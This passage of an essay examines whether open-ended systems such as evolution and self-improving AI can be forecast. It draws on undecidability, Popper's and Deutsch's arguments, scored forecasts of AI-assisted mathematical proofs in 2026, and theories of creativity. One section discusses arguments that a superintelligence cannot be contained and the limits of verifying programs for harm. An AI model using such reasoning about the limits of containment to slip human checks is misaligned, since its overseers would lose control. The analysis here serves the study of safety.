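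On another reading, a process is irreducible if no other method's running time grows more slowly as the task gets longer. Slower growth guarantees a faster method only when the task is long enough. For example, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps is quicker than one that takes 100*n* steps until *n* reaches 10, after which it is increasingly slower. On a further reading, prediction is like the problem of finding the shortest route through a hundred towns. An exact solution may take impossibly long, but people often find good approximate routes quickly.

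Tabatabaei Ghomi then points out that even the best scientific predictions are imperfect. Forecasters grade predictions with measures such as the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. In his example, two forecasters each predict rain correctly on six days out of ten. One is 60% confident every time and scores 0.48, while the other is 90% confident and scores 0.66, so the first is clearly more useful, though neither is perfect. He also quotes a 1984 paper in which Wolfram wrote that the long-run entropy of complex automata, a measure of their disorder, is in general impossible to compute to arbitrary precision, but that "bounds on it could be given".

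The argument refutes the claim that irreducibility guarantees unpredictability. Tabatabaei Ghomi goes further and writes that irreducibility disappears in a coarse-grained view, but his example, the reduction of rule 110 to rule 0, is too trivial to support such a general claim. His argument doesn't guarantee that a useful approximation exists in any given case. Approximation may also be of limited help in predicting whether a program will ever do one particular thing, because the answer could depend on a small detail late in the run. Even then, a well-founded probability would be more useful than no prediction.

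### Undecidability and open-ended evolution

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, directly connect undecidability with open-endedness. Their basic tool is descriptive complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of digits. A million zeros have low descriptive complexity because a very short program can print them, but a million random digits almost certainly have high descriptive complexity because the program has to contain roughly the whole string.

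One model represents an evolving organism or population as a system with a computable rule, a starting state and an environment. The system is adapted when its state contains nearly all the information in a description of the environment, so that a short program can compute that description from the state. For example, an organism that must find food on a grid is adapted if a short program can compute the food's coordinates from its genetic code.

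Suppose an algorithm could recognise adaptation. A program could then run the system from the start, apply the algorithm at every step, and print the number of the first step at which the system is adapted. If that number is δ, the program amounts to a description of δ. It contains the recognising algorithm *D*, the system's rule *S*, the environment *E*, the starting state *M*₀ and a few connecting lines, so

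K(δ) ≤ K(*D*) + K(*S*) + K(*E*) + K(*M*₀) + a constant,

where K stands for descriptive complexity. Everything on the right is fixed before the system starts. If it adds up to 10,000 bits, the first adapted time cannot be a number that takes 20,000 bits to describe. Conversely, if the first adapted time is that complex, no recogniser of that size exists. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove that such cases occur by building the halting problem into a system. It produces an unhelpful string until some chosen program halts, and reproduces its environment from then on, so anyone who could always tell when it adapts could tell when programs halt.

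The result about open-endedness depends on the definition. In a weak sense, a system is open-ended if, at any time, a more complex state is still to come. If complexity means descriptive complexity, a program that lists every string of 0s and 1s in order of length is open-ended in this sense, yet it is wholly predictable. Any string can be worked out from its position without going through the list. If the empty string is number zero, for example, string number one million is 1,000,001 written in binary without its first digit.

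Complexity in this list also keeps collapsing, because a string made up entirely of zeros turns up at every length. Strong open-ended evolution requires complexity to grow without dropping back significantly. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues measure it in three ways, all of which rate random strings as simple:

- Sophistication divides a near-shortest description into a program that captures the structure of an object and leftover data without structure, and counts only the program.
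- Coarse sophistication also penalises descriptions for being longer than they need to be.
- Busy beaver logical depth is based on how long a short description takes to produce the object, on a scale set by the slowest programs that eventually halt.

They prove that if a system keeps adapting to a changing environment and shows strong open-ended evolution by these measures, no algorithm can list the times at which it is adapted. Such an algorithm would be a fixed program that computes the *i*th adapted time from *i*. For infinitely many values of *i*, the number adds no structure beyond what the program supplies, so sophistication at those times could grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of *i*, which is too slow for strong open-endedness. Partial lists are limited in a similar way, since any algorithm can identify only finitely many of the adapted states.

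An observer can still compute any individual state by running the system's computable rule to step *t*, but no algorithm can pick out all the steps that will matter. The proof also assumes a deterministic system with unlimited possible states, and it covers only the three measures. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that the theorem extends to every adequate measure, but acknowledge that a known method of generating "deep" strings may be a counterexample. Their only example of strong open-ended evolution comes from a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which no computer could run because it would require a solution to the halting problem.

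The descriptive complexity of a step's number also grows slowly, because the number takes very few digits to write. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues reply that one second in the modelled world might correspond to an exponential number of computational steps, but this does not help with anything people could watch. A computer that took a billion billion steps a second for ten billion years would take about 3 × 10³⁵ steps, and the number of any one of them fits into 118 binary digits. Almost any interesting system and environment would take more than that to describe, so the inequality would not rule out a recogniser for any adaptation that anyone will ever see.

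### Finite machines

Real computers have limited memory, so the assumption of unlimited states doesn't hold for them. A deterministic machine with *N* possible states and no outside input must return to an earlier state within *N* steps, after which it repeats forever. Its halting problem is therefore decidable, because if it hasn't stopped after *N* steps, it never will. This test is practical for rule 110 on a ring of ten cells, which has 1,024 states, but not on a ring of 300 cells, which has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For real machines, then, these questions are answerable in principle but difficult in practice, as chess is.

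Limited memory also rules out open-endedness in its strictest form. Sigaud and colleagues' definition requires a system to keep producing new artifacts forever, which a machine that eventually repeats itself cannot do. Adams, Zenil, Davies and Walker (2017) developed definitions for finite systems. They asked whether one part of a system can run without repeating itself for longer than it could alone. Ten cells alone must repeat within 1,024 steps, but ten cells coupled to an environment of another ten have 1,048,576 joint states, so they can go much longer without repeating. Adams and colleagues concluded that the general mechanism is state-dependence, in which the rules change with the state of the system. Since every such system is finite, their result suggests that novelty can last a very long time without undecidability.

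*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, from December 2025, uses simulations to look for a link between open-ended evolution and undecidability. A random Boolean network consists of nodes that are on or off. Each node updates by applying a randomly chosen rule to the states of a few other nodes. The researchers simulated 1,000 networks of 100 nodes at each level of connectivity, running each network for a million steps. Their score, Ω, rises when a network settles into a repeating cycle, stays there for a while, then leaves and finds another. It falls to zero if the network stays in one cycle or never repeats an earlier state.

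Ordinary deterministic networks scored close to zero. Networks with mechanisms that the researchers call "undecidability-adjacent", such as random switching between sets of rules or logics that allow contradictions, could score much higher. The best mechanism depended on the wiring and the timing. Switching between sets of rules did best in sparse, uniform networks, but scored almost zero in irregular ones whose nodes updated in random groups.

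These results provide little evidence about undecidability. A network of 100 nodes is finite, and all the added mechanisms introduce randomness. A deterministic network can enter only one cycle, so its score was bound to be close to zero. The researchers also tried Ω on cellular automata, and rule 110, which has proven undecidable behaviour, scored lower than rules 90 and 150, whose simple arithmetic makes them much easier to analyse. They describe Ω as a measure of one aspect of open-endedness over a limited time, which fairly describes what they tested.

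### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the theory of computation to AI safety in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). They assume that a superintelligence, an agent far more intelligent than any human, would contain a program that includes every program a universal machine can run, on inputs that might be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require people to simulate this program, which they argue is infeasible both in theory and in practice. The theoretical obstacle is the same as in the file-deletion example, because a perfect test for harm could also be used to determine which programs halt.

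*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey, lists this among the proved results and concludes that theorems of this type rule out a 100% guarantee of security. It also warns that some impossibility theorems are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions. This one depends mainly on the assumption that the system includes every program. The result excludes a guarantee that covers all possible programs, but engineers need a guarantee only for the program they intend to run, and they can design that program to make proofs about it easier. They can also refuse to run anything they cannot verify, although a checker this strict must reject some safe programs. Any machine that people build will be finite, so the obstacle in a real case would be the size of the computation, which may be just as serious.

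One reply to Alfonseca and colleagues is that people could build only machines that are guaranteed to halt, for instance by using a programming language in which the number of repetitions is set before each loop begins. The halting problem then no longer arises, and anyone can find out what a program does with a particular input by running it in isolation. But a program can do harm before it halts, and a guarantee of halting does not show what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried.

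A program might take a number *n*, run another program P for *n* steps, and do something harmful if P has stopped by then. This program halts for every *n*, but whether any *n* triggers the harm depends on whether P ever stops, so no algorithm can answer that question for every P. Limiting the input's length makes the question decidable, because there are only finitely many inputs to try. But there are about 10³⁰¹ inputs of 1,000 bits, which is too many to try one by one. The designers would need a proof that covers large groups of inputs at once, and whether they could find one would depend on the program they had chosen to build.

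## The view that future knowledge cannot be known in advance

Many of the artifacts people want from open-ended systems are discoveries, such as proofs, drugs and scientific theories. The philosopher Karl Popper, writing about human history, argued that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, because predicting a discovery would mean already having it. The physicist David Deutsch later extended the argument, and Hughes and colleagues cite him when they describe the creation of knowledge as unpredictable.

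### Popper's argument

Popper's target was historicism, his name for theories that claim to predict the course of history from its laws or trends. One of his main examples was Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper reduced his case to five steps, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, examines one by one. In outline:

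1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore a theoretical science of history, comparable to theoretical physics, is impossible.
5. Historicism aims at such a science, so it fails.

McDonough illustrates the first three steps with Thomas Malthus, who concluded from the resources and population trends of his day that mass starvation was coming. Malthus could not have accounted for what people later learned about producing food. Sometimes the prediction is itself the new knowledge. For example, capitalists could read Marx, learn which weaknesses he thought would destroy capitalism, and correct them.

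Step 3 claims more than the first two steps support. They show at most that nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge. Popper accepted something like this, since he said the argument does not refute every kind of social prediction and allowed that economists can predict what will happen under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he also distinguished universal laws from trends, which can reverse when the conditions behind them change. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repetitive.

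Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* points out that someone might know one important future development even if nobody can know them all. Present knowledge can rule out some future discoveries. For example, Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number, so nobody will ever discover one.

Step 1 also depends on a prediction, because the argument applies to the future only if new knowledge continues to influence events. Popper thought this extremely likely. He was therefore a historicist in a weak sense, since he relied on a broad regularity in history while denying that anyone could predict what people would learn. These two positions are consistent, but together they imply that some predictions about knowledge are possible. Hudelson, a critic discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, went further, arguing in 1980 that Popper had not shown that laws of social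 development are impossible or unknowable.

### From a tautology to a limit on forecasting

Popper found step 2 convincing because "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Taken literally, this is nearly a tautology, because if people will learn something only tomorrow, they don't know it today. Mises Wire compares it to a professor who tells students that they can't know the right answers to questions they don't know the right answers to. The professor is correct, but hasn't shown that the exam contains any such questions.

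Popper can answer this objection fairly easily, because he begins his sentence by supposing that knowledge grows, and Mises Wire agrees that it very probably will. The more serious problem is that forecasting something doesn't require knowing it. On the night before an election count, nobody knows who has won, but the polls may justify 95% confidence in one candidate. For the slogan to limit forecasting, Popper needs a further premise, that nobody can have good grounds for expecting a discovery without already possessing it. This premise is informative but often false. At the start of the twentieth century, for example, some people predicted television without understanding how to make a television set.

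Probability theory offers a version of the slogan that is both exact and informative. Let *p* be the probability that someone gives a claim today, and *P* the probability they will give it tomorrow, after seeing new evidence. If their probabilities are consistent and they expect to revise them correctly, then

E[*P*] = *p*.

For example, suppose a mathematician is 92% sure that a conjecture is true, and knows that a proof or disproof will arrive tomorrow. She has a 92% chance of ending the day at 100% and an 8% chance of ending it at zero, so her expected probability tomorrow is still 92%. If she could foresee ending at 100%, she would have reason to be at 100% already. Popper is right to the extent that she can't predict which way the news will move her on average, but her 92% is already a useful forecast.

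### Whether a predictor can predict its own results

Popper admitted that the slogan was not a logical proof. In two papers in 1950 and in *The Open Universe* (1982), he developed a formal argument that no scientific predictor can predict its own future results by scientific methods. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his statement that this holds for "a human scientist or a calculating machine". McDonough traces step 2 to Popper's indeterminism, his belief that the world is less like a clock than a cloud. The argument about predictors does not need that belief, because it is meant to apply even to a deterministic machine.

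Feedback is one obstacle to self-prediction. A machine could print a prediction at noon of whether its lamp will be on at one o'clock, then set the lamp to the opposite of what it predicted. Every prediction it printed would be wrong, for much the same reason that the program D defeats any supposed solution to the halting problem. A bystander who understood the wiring and read the printout could still predict the lamp correctly. The machine's prediction fails because it affects the thing predicted, as Marx's did if capitalists acted on it.

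Even without feedback, timing is a problem. If a computer will finish a long calculation at one o'clock, it can't print the exact result at noon unless it finds a quicker method, in which case it will have computed the result by noon. Partial predictions of a result are still possible. For example, anyone multiplying 7,919 by 6,841 can see immediately that the answer ends in 9 and is less than 56 million (8,000 times 7,000), before working out that it is 54,173,879.

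Popper concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. An outside observer can predict a system's discoveries by running an exact copy of it on a faster machine, but this does not let the society that contains both machines predict its own discoveries. If the original will find a proof after ten weeks and the copy runs ten times as fast, the observer will have the proof after one week and can predict the original's output nine weeks ahead. The observer does this by discovering the proof first, so nobody in that society has it before the first week is over.

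A faster predictor therefore makes the discovery happen sooner, but does not make it available now. This would still be very useful to someone overseeing the original system, who would have nine weeks to examine its output before the system produced it. The method works only if the copy is faithful, which is hard to achieve for a system that learns from people or the internet.

### Predicting a discovery and making it

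Anyone who can predict every line of a mathematical proof already has the proof. Predicting the statement it proves is much easier. Bernhard Riemann, for example, stated the Riemann hypothesis in 1859 but could not prove it.

In the empirical sciences, the difference between predicting and discovering can be a matter of degree. In the nineteenth century, Adams and Leverrier independently used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be. Galle then found Neptune there from the Berlin observatory. Adams and Leverrier had predicted the content of Galle's discovery in detail, and arguably made much of it themselves, but someone still had to look through a telescope to find out whether they were right.

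A forecaster can also predict whether, when or in which field a discovery will come, or who will make it, without predicting its content. Deutsch denies that this helps when the outcome depends on new knowledge. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that such outcomes have no knowable probabilities. A person playing Russian roulette can calculate the risk because they know the number of chambers and bullets. The future of civilisation depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet, so any calculation lacks some of its inputs. Deutsch calls claims to know such outcomes "prophecy" and reserves "prediction" for conclusions that follow from good explanations.

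This is a stronger claim than Popper's slogan, because it rejects probabilities as well as certainties. It is plausible for some questions. In 1850 nobody knew that atoms have nuclei, so an estimate of the chance of nuclear power within a century would have meant very little. But missing knowledge matters only if the outcome is sensitive to it, and past frequencies can sometimes take its place. For example, a forecaster can use them to estimate how many of the Darwin Gödel Machine's next agents will still be able to edit code. Deutsch could reply that such a frequency is only a trend, and that one clever modification might end it. That is a good reason for the forecaster to be less confident, but some estimates would still be better than others.

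Deutsch's claim can be tested to some extent. If probabilities for such events were meaningless, forecasters who estimate them should do no better in the long run than people who make them up. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Forecasting skill is therefore real, even for events that depend on human choices. However, many of these questions cover periods too short for new discoveries to make much difference, and Alexander says researchers still need to learn how far the success extends to other kinds of question.

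### Forecasts of AI discoveries in mathematics

Mathematical discoveries are a better test, and several were made in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

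Forecasters were most accurate about the answer itself. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 63 people gave a combined probability of 92% that the Riemann hypothesis would turn out to be true if anyone settled it by 2100 (*Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*). Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the conclusion did not surprise mathematicians, who had widely assumed it for decades.

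Most forecasts of when the proof would come were much too late. About a year before it came, the median estimate on Metaculus was December 2059. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, speculated in 2026 that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate prediction records, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Tabatabaei Ghomi uses a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). On that scale, giving 92% to the right answer scores 0.013, and giving 10% to something that then happens scores 1.62.

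One miss does not show that 10% was unreasonable, since events with that probability should happen one time in ten. But Metaculus's forecast for the previous Millennium problem was also too late. Its median date for the next solution was September 2031, with a range from October 2028 to February 2036. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Looking back at these cases involves some selection, because people pay more attention to forecasts of events that have just happened.

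A few forecasts of timing did well. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus users whether this would happen before July 2025. The users gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. At the start of 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and press reports later suggested he meant Navier–Stokes. He was roughly right about the date, and apparently about the problem, but a different company solved it. He had inside knowledge of the work, but also an interest in sounding optimistic.

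Another forecast succeeded with little need to foresee discoveries. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives a 2% chance that AI will have solved a Millennium problem, or substantially helped to, by 2027. The question counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute recognised the solution, which takes at least two years after publication, so a qualifying solution had to appear by the end of 2025. AI has helped to solve two of the problems, but the 2% still looks very safe because Mayland based it on this rule. His forecast for 2030 was 40%, about twice the panel's median, and remains open.

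The experts closest to the subject had little warning. A few months before the proof, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the Riemann hypothesis as no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that at dinner the night before he heard the news, someone asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He advised against being sure of such things any more, which was good advice but not a forecast that can be scored.

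### Who made the discoveries, and how

Forecasts of who would make the discovery did better than forecasts of when, although the evidence is thin. *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, a play-money market with 16 traders, gave 75% to no proof, 20% to humans and AI working together, 3% to AI alone and 1.7% to humans alone. The traders doubted that a proof would come so soon, but they correctly favored collaboration, which had about 81% of the probability they gave to a proof.

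Predictions of the method were either too vague to test properly or hard to compare with the result. Tao said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This may fit Tao's remark, but many other proofs would too. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey from February, was more specific. It outlined a strategy of approximating the zeta function, on which the hypothesis depends, with finite products over primes, and showing that the zeros of the approximations converge to the true ones. Comparing this strategy with the proof will take time.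 Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it unreadable.

The Unique Games Conjecture is a clearer case. It implies that, for many optimisation problems, approximate answers even slightly better than those from a standard method are infeasibly hard to compute. OpenAI released an AI-written proof in October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent many years trying to prove the conjecture but found the proof's method foreign. Proofs in this area rely on codes, which are ways of writing information so that a few spot checks reveal errors. According to her, this proof used a new recursive code, which she called "some alien craziness", instead of either of two familiar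 ones. She still thinks there may be a proof based on a more natural code.

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP separate the answer from its details even more sharply. The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products of its entries, like the determinant but without the minus signs. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix with a number of operations that grows only polynomially in *n*. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs on the same day in November 2026. For some positive constants *c*, which may differ between the two, they show that for large *n* the circuit needs at least

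exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations (Anthropic) and exp(*c*(log *n*)^(5/4)) operations (OpenAI).

Since *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*), the expressions exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) and exp(*c*(log *n*)^(5/4)) equal *n* raised to the powers *c*(log *n*)^(1/3) and *c*(log *n*)^(1/4). These exponents grow without limit, so both expressions eventually overtake any polynomial, but the exponents grow very slowly. If *c* were 1 and *n* were a million, they would be about 2.4 and 1.9. The best known method takes vastly more operations, roughly 2ⁿ. Valiant predicted the theorem almost fifty years ahead, but his conjecture gave no reason to expect either 4/3 or 5/4.

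In these cases, the main content of the discovery was easier to predict than its date, though Popper's argument might lead us to expect the opposite. Mathematicians had stated each question decades earlier and had good reasons to favour one of its two possible answers. The proofs were much less predictable, as Popper would expect, since having a proof in advance would amount to making the discovery.

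Most discoveries don't begin with a yes-or-no question agreed in advance. Earlier in 2026, an Anthropic employee gave Claude the Riemann hypothesis to prove. Claude failed, but during the attempt it unexpectedly improved a related result, raising the proportion of the zeta function's zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Someone asked only whether Claude would prove the hypothesis could have correctly answered no, and would have had no reason to estimate the probability of what Claude found.

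## The view that the range of possible outputs cannot be listed in advance

A more imaginative forecaster might have asked whether Claude would improve the result about the zeta function's zeros. But some theorists of evolution hold that no forecaster, however imaginative, could list everything evolution might produce, and that probabilities can't be assigned without such a list. Whether this is also true of open-ended software depends on what counts as a possibility, which creativity researchers have tried to define precisely.

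### Boden's three kinds of creativity

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Boden (2009) describes three ways of producing new ideas. One of these, combinational creativity, puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. For example, JAPE, a program that makes punning riddles, produced one in which a murderer with fibre is a cereal killer.

Exploratory creativity takes place within a conceptual space, the set of things that can be made under given rules or in a given style. David Cope's program Emmy, for instance, composed new mazurkas in the style of Chopin. They were good enough to change the mind of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had thought such a program could not do this.

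Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. If all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene can't be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé had to change that rule to propose that benzene was a ring, and chemists then spent many years exploring the new space of ring-shaped molecules.

*Creativity in a Nutshell* matches three kinds of creativity, combinational, exploratory and transformational, with three sorts of surprise. A new combination is surprising because it is improbable, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning a horse race, but a bookmaker can still quote odds on it. An exploratory idea is surprising because nobody had noticed that it fits a familiar style. Someone could in principle have found it by working through the rules, although the possibilities can be finite but astronomically many, as in chess. A transformational idea is surprising because it seemed impossible.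 For example, a list of every molecule the old rules of chemistry allowed would not have included the benzene ring.

Transformation is therefore the main obstacle to listing outputs in advance. But Boden admits that the boundary between transformation and exploration is not sharp, because any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that wasn't possible before. She suggests counting superficial changes as exploration, so people still have to judge how deep a change is.

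### Transformation as a search through rules

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, turns Boden's account into a formal one. It starts with a universe, *U*, that contains every possible concept, finished or unfinished, including an empty one. A creative system then has three sets of rules:

- *R* determines which members of *U* belong to the conceptual space.
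- *T* determines how a particular creator moves from concepts already found to new ones.
- *E* determines how valuable a concept is.

An expert organist and a beginner who both harmonise a tune in the style of Bach have the same *R*, but the expert has a much better *T*.

A toy example, not from Wiggins, shows why the separation matters. Suppose the concepts are strings of the letters a and b, *R* admits only palindromes, and *E* favours strings with more a's than b's. The creator starts with the empty string, and *T* allows only one kind of move, adding the same letter at both ends. The creator can produce aa and baab, but it can't reach aba, a valuable string in the space, because every string it produces has an even length. Changing *T* so that the creator can also start with a single letter solves the problem. Admitting the string ab, which isn't a palindrome, would require changing *R*.

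Wiggins treats a change to either *R* or *T* as a transformation, but Boden had only changes to *R* in mind. *T* can also lead outside the space that *R* defines, which Wiggins calls aberration. If the results are valuable, a sensible response is to widen *R* to include them.

The rules are themselves texts in some language, so a system can search through rules in the same way as it searches through concepts. Wiggins takes the set of all texts in that language, *L*, as a second universe:

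exploring concepts: search *U*, using *R*, *T* and *E*

exploring rules: search *L*, using *R*_L, *T*_L and *E*_L

Here *R*_L determines which sets of rules are admissible, *T*_L determines how to get from one set to another, and *E*_L determines which sets are better. At a minimum, a new set of rules is an improvement if it gives the creator access to a valuable concept that was previously unavailable. A transformation in the search for concepts is then an ordinary step in the search for sets of rules. Boden replies that exploration and transformation still differ, because exploration leaves all the original rules unchanged and transformation alters some of them, even if the higher-level rules that direct the change stay fixed.

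Both descriptions seem correct, but Wiggins's is more useful to a forecaster. If transformation is a search through *L*, its results lie in a larger space that someone could have specified beforehand. However, Wiggins assumes this by taking it as an axiom that *U* contains every possible concept. The theorists of evolution deny that anyone could specify such a universe.

### Novelty that changes the model

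In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) propose a similar scheme for open-ended systems in general, classifying novelty by what it does to a scientist's model of the system. Variation stays within the model, as when a finch's beak gets longer. Innovation changes the model, as when a new species joins an ecosystem. Emergence changes the meta-model, the language of concepts in which the model is written. For example, a model without levels of organisation cannot express an animal and the bacteria living in it coming to form a single larger unit. Taylor, in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, renames this third type transformational novelty and notes that the scheme closely resembles Boden's.

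The type of a novelty depends on the observer's model. As Banzhaf and colleagues point out, a biologist whose model already included a new species would not have to revise it when that species appeared. Once scientists have added major evolutionary transitions to their meta-model, the next such transition no longer counts as emergence. Taylor finds this unsatisfactory and would compare every novelty with the observers' initial model. Under either approach, a novelty can fall outside one observer's model even if another observer could have provided for it.

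Four of the same researchers ask in *Open-Endedness: Definitions and Shortcuts* whether a program with fixed code can be open-ended. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose cells are alive or dead. Patterns called gliders travel across the grid, although the code has rules only for cells. An observer who adds gliders to a model of the running program has therefore witnessed emergence. But the researchers doubt that such a program could keep producing emergence, because its code can't use gliders directly. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to using what it produces, since a tool that one agent writes becomes part of the program that its descendants run and revise.

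### The swim bladder

The strongest form of the view comes from *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012). Its main example is the swim bladder, an organ that lets a fish hover without sinking or rising. It evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. Water got into some of these lungs, and the ratio of air to water affected how well the fish floated. Biologists call this preadaptation, in which a side effect with no importance in one environment becomes a new function in another. The swim bladder then made it possible for a worm or bacterium to evolve to live only in swim bladders.

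Longo and colleagues think nobody could name all the preadaptations that might arise in humans over the next three million years, because nobody can name all the environments in which selection might act, say which features would matter, or know when the list was complete. They conclude that "we do not even know what 'can' happen", let alone what will.

From this they argue that evolution has no fixed phase space, the physicist's term for the set of all states a system could be in. Kauffman restates the argument in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) and contrasts evolution with seven balls on a billiard table. A physicist can describe every possible arrangement of the balls before anyone strikes one. Without a phase space, Longo and colleagues say, nobody can write equations of motion for evolution or assign probabilities to its results. A die has six faces, and its symmetry justifies giving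 each face a probability of one sixth. In *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009), Kauffman makes the same point about a choice among *N* doors. If nothing favours any door, each gets a probability of 1/*N*, but nobody knows *N* for evolution.

Being unable to specify the possibilities in advance is a different problem from having too many of them. There are 20 standard amino acids, so there are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long. Longo and colleagues point out that the universe has not had nearly enough time to make them all, but we can still specify the whole set. They also accept that glass never visits all the states open to it, and that physicists can still describe those states within a fixed space. Physicists can even handle a changing number of variables, as in a gas that gains and loses particles, because they already know what any new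 particle will be like. In evolution, however, a new variable may be of a kind that nobody has thought of.

Longo and colleagues claim that no algorithm could list the uses of a part, because those uses are indefinite and have no natural order. But any use that can be described in words has a finite description, and a simple program can list all finite texts in order of length. The list would eventually include a description of the swim bladder's function. However, the program could not distinguish descriptions of real uses from other texts, and Longo and colleagues add that new functions may need new words, whose meaning depends on circumstances that don't exist yet. Their argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about recognising possibilities than about listing them.

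The step about probability is also weak. A forecaster doesn't need a list of every detailed outcome, because broad categories can cover them all. For example, within a million years either some fish species will lose its swim bladder or none will, and the forecaster can give each a probability based on how often species have lost theirs before. The argument does show that a forecaster can't divide the probability equally among all the functions that might evolve, and can allow for a function nobody has imagined only by leaving some probability for "something else".

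### A list of everything a program could print

A simple reply is available for software, which is that every program's outputs belong to a set that anyone can specify beforehand. Suppose a program prints at most 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 30, which is enough for lower-case English letters, a space and a few punctuation marks. The number of possible texts that are exactly 1,000 characters long is

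30¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10^(1000 × log₁₀ 30) ≈ 10¹⁴⁷⁷.

Including all the shorter texts adds only about 3% to the total. As long as the limits on length and alphabet hold, the program can't print anything outside this set, however much it learns or rewrites itself.

The reply is correct, but this bound gives almost no information. The set contains every English paragraph that fits, including instructions for taking a safe dose of a medicine and instructions for taking a fatal one. A bound is informative if it excludes something the observer cares about, or if the set is small enough to check. For example, a traffic-light controller might have only four possible outputs, so an engineer can confirm that none of them shows green in both directions.

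Knowing how a program moves through its space of possible outputs can be more informative than knowing the space. Boden compares two artists who bred images by computer, with people choosing which images would become parents. Karl Sims let his program nest one image-making program inside another. Its images could lose all resemblance to their ancestors, and people who tried to steer it towards certain colours or shapes soon got features they didn't want. William Latham allowed only small changes, such as altering a number. He could not have imagined the results, but they stayed recognisably in his style. On the same screen, both programs would have had the same set of possible images, so the useful difference was in the rules for moving through that set, which Wiggins calls *T*.

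A complete list of outputs also leaves out what each output means and does. Answering "yes" to a question about the weather is harmless, but answering "yes" to a request for permission to delete a company's records may be disastrous. A text of 1,000 characters may be a program that prints text endlessly when run.

Boden describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to produce oscillators, circuits that generate a regular signal, in real hardware. The researchers could have listed the possible switch settings in advance, but the effect of one output amazed them. The algorithm had produced a primitive radio receiver, which was picking up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. The circuit board was acting as an aerial, and the behaviour also depended on a soldering iron left plugged in on a bench.

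Boden uses the radio to refute critics who had argued that a new kind of sensor could arise only in biology. The example also supports Longo and colleagues, because the circuit's possible uses depended on surroundings that nobody had thought to describe. The argument about the swim bladder therefore also applies to the effects of software's outputs, though not to the outputs themselves.

### Whether language models are confined to their training data

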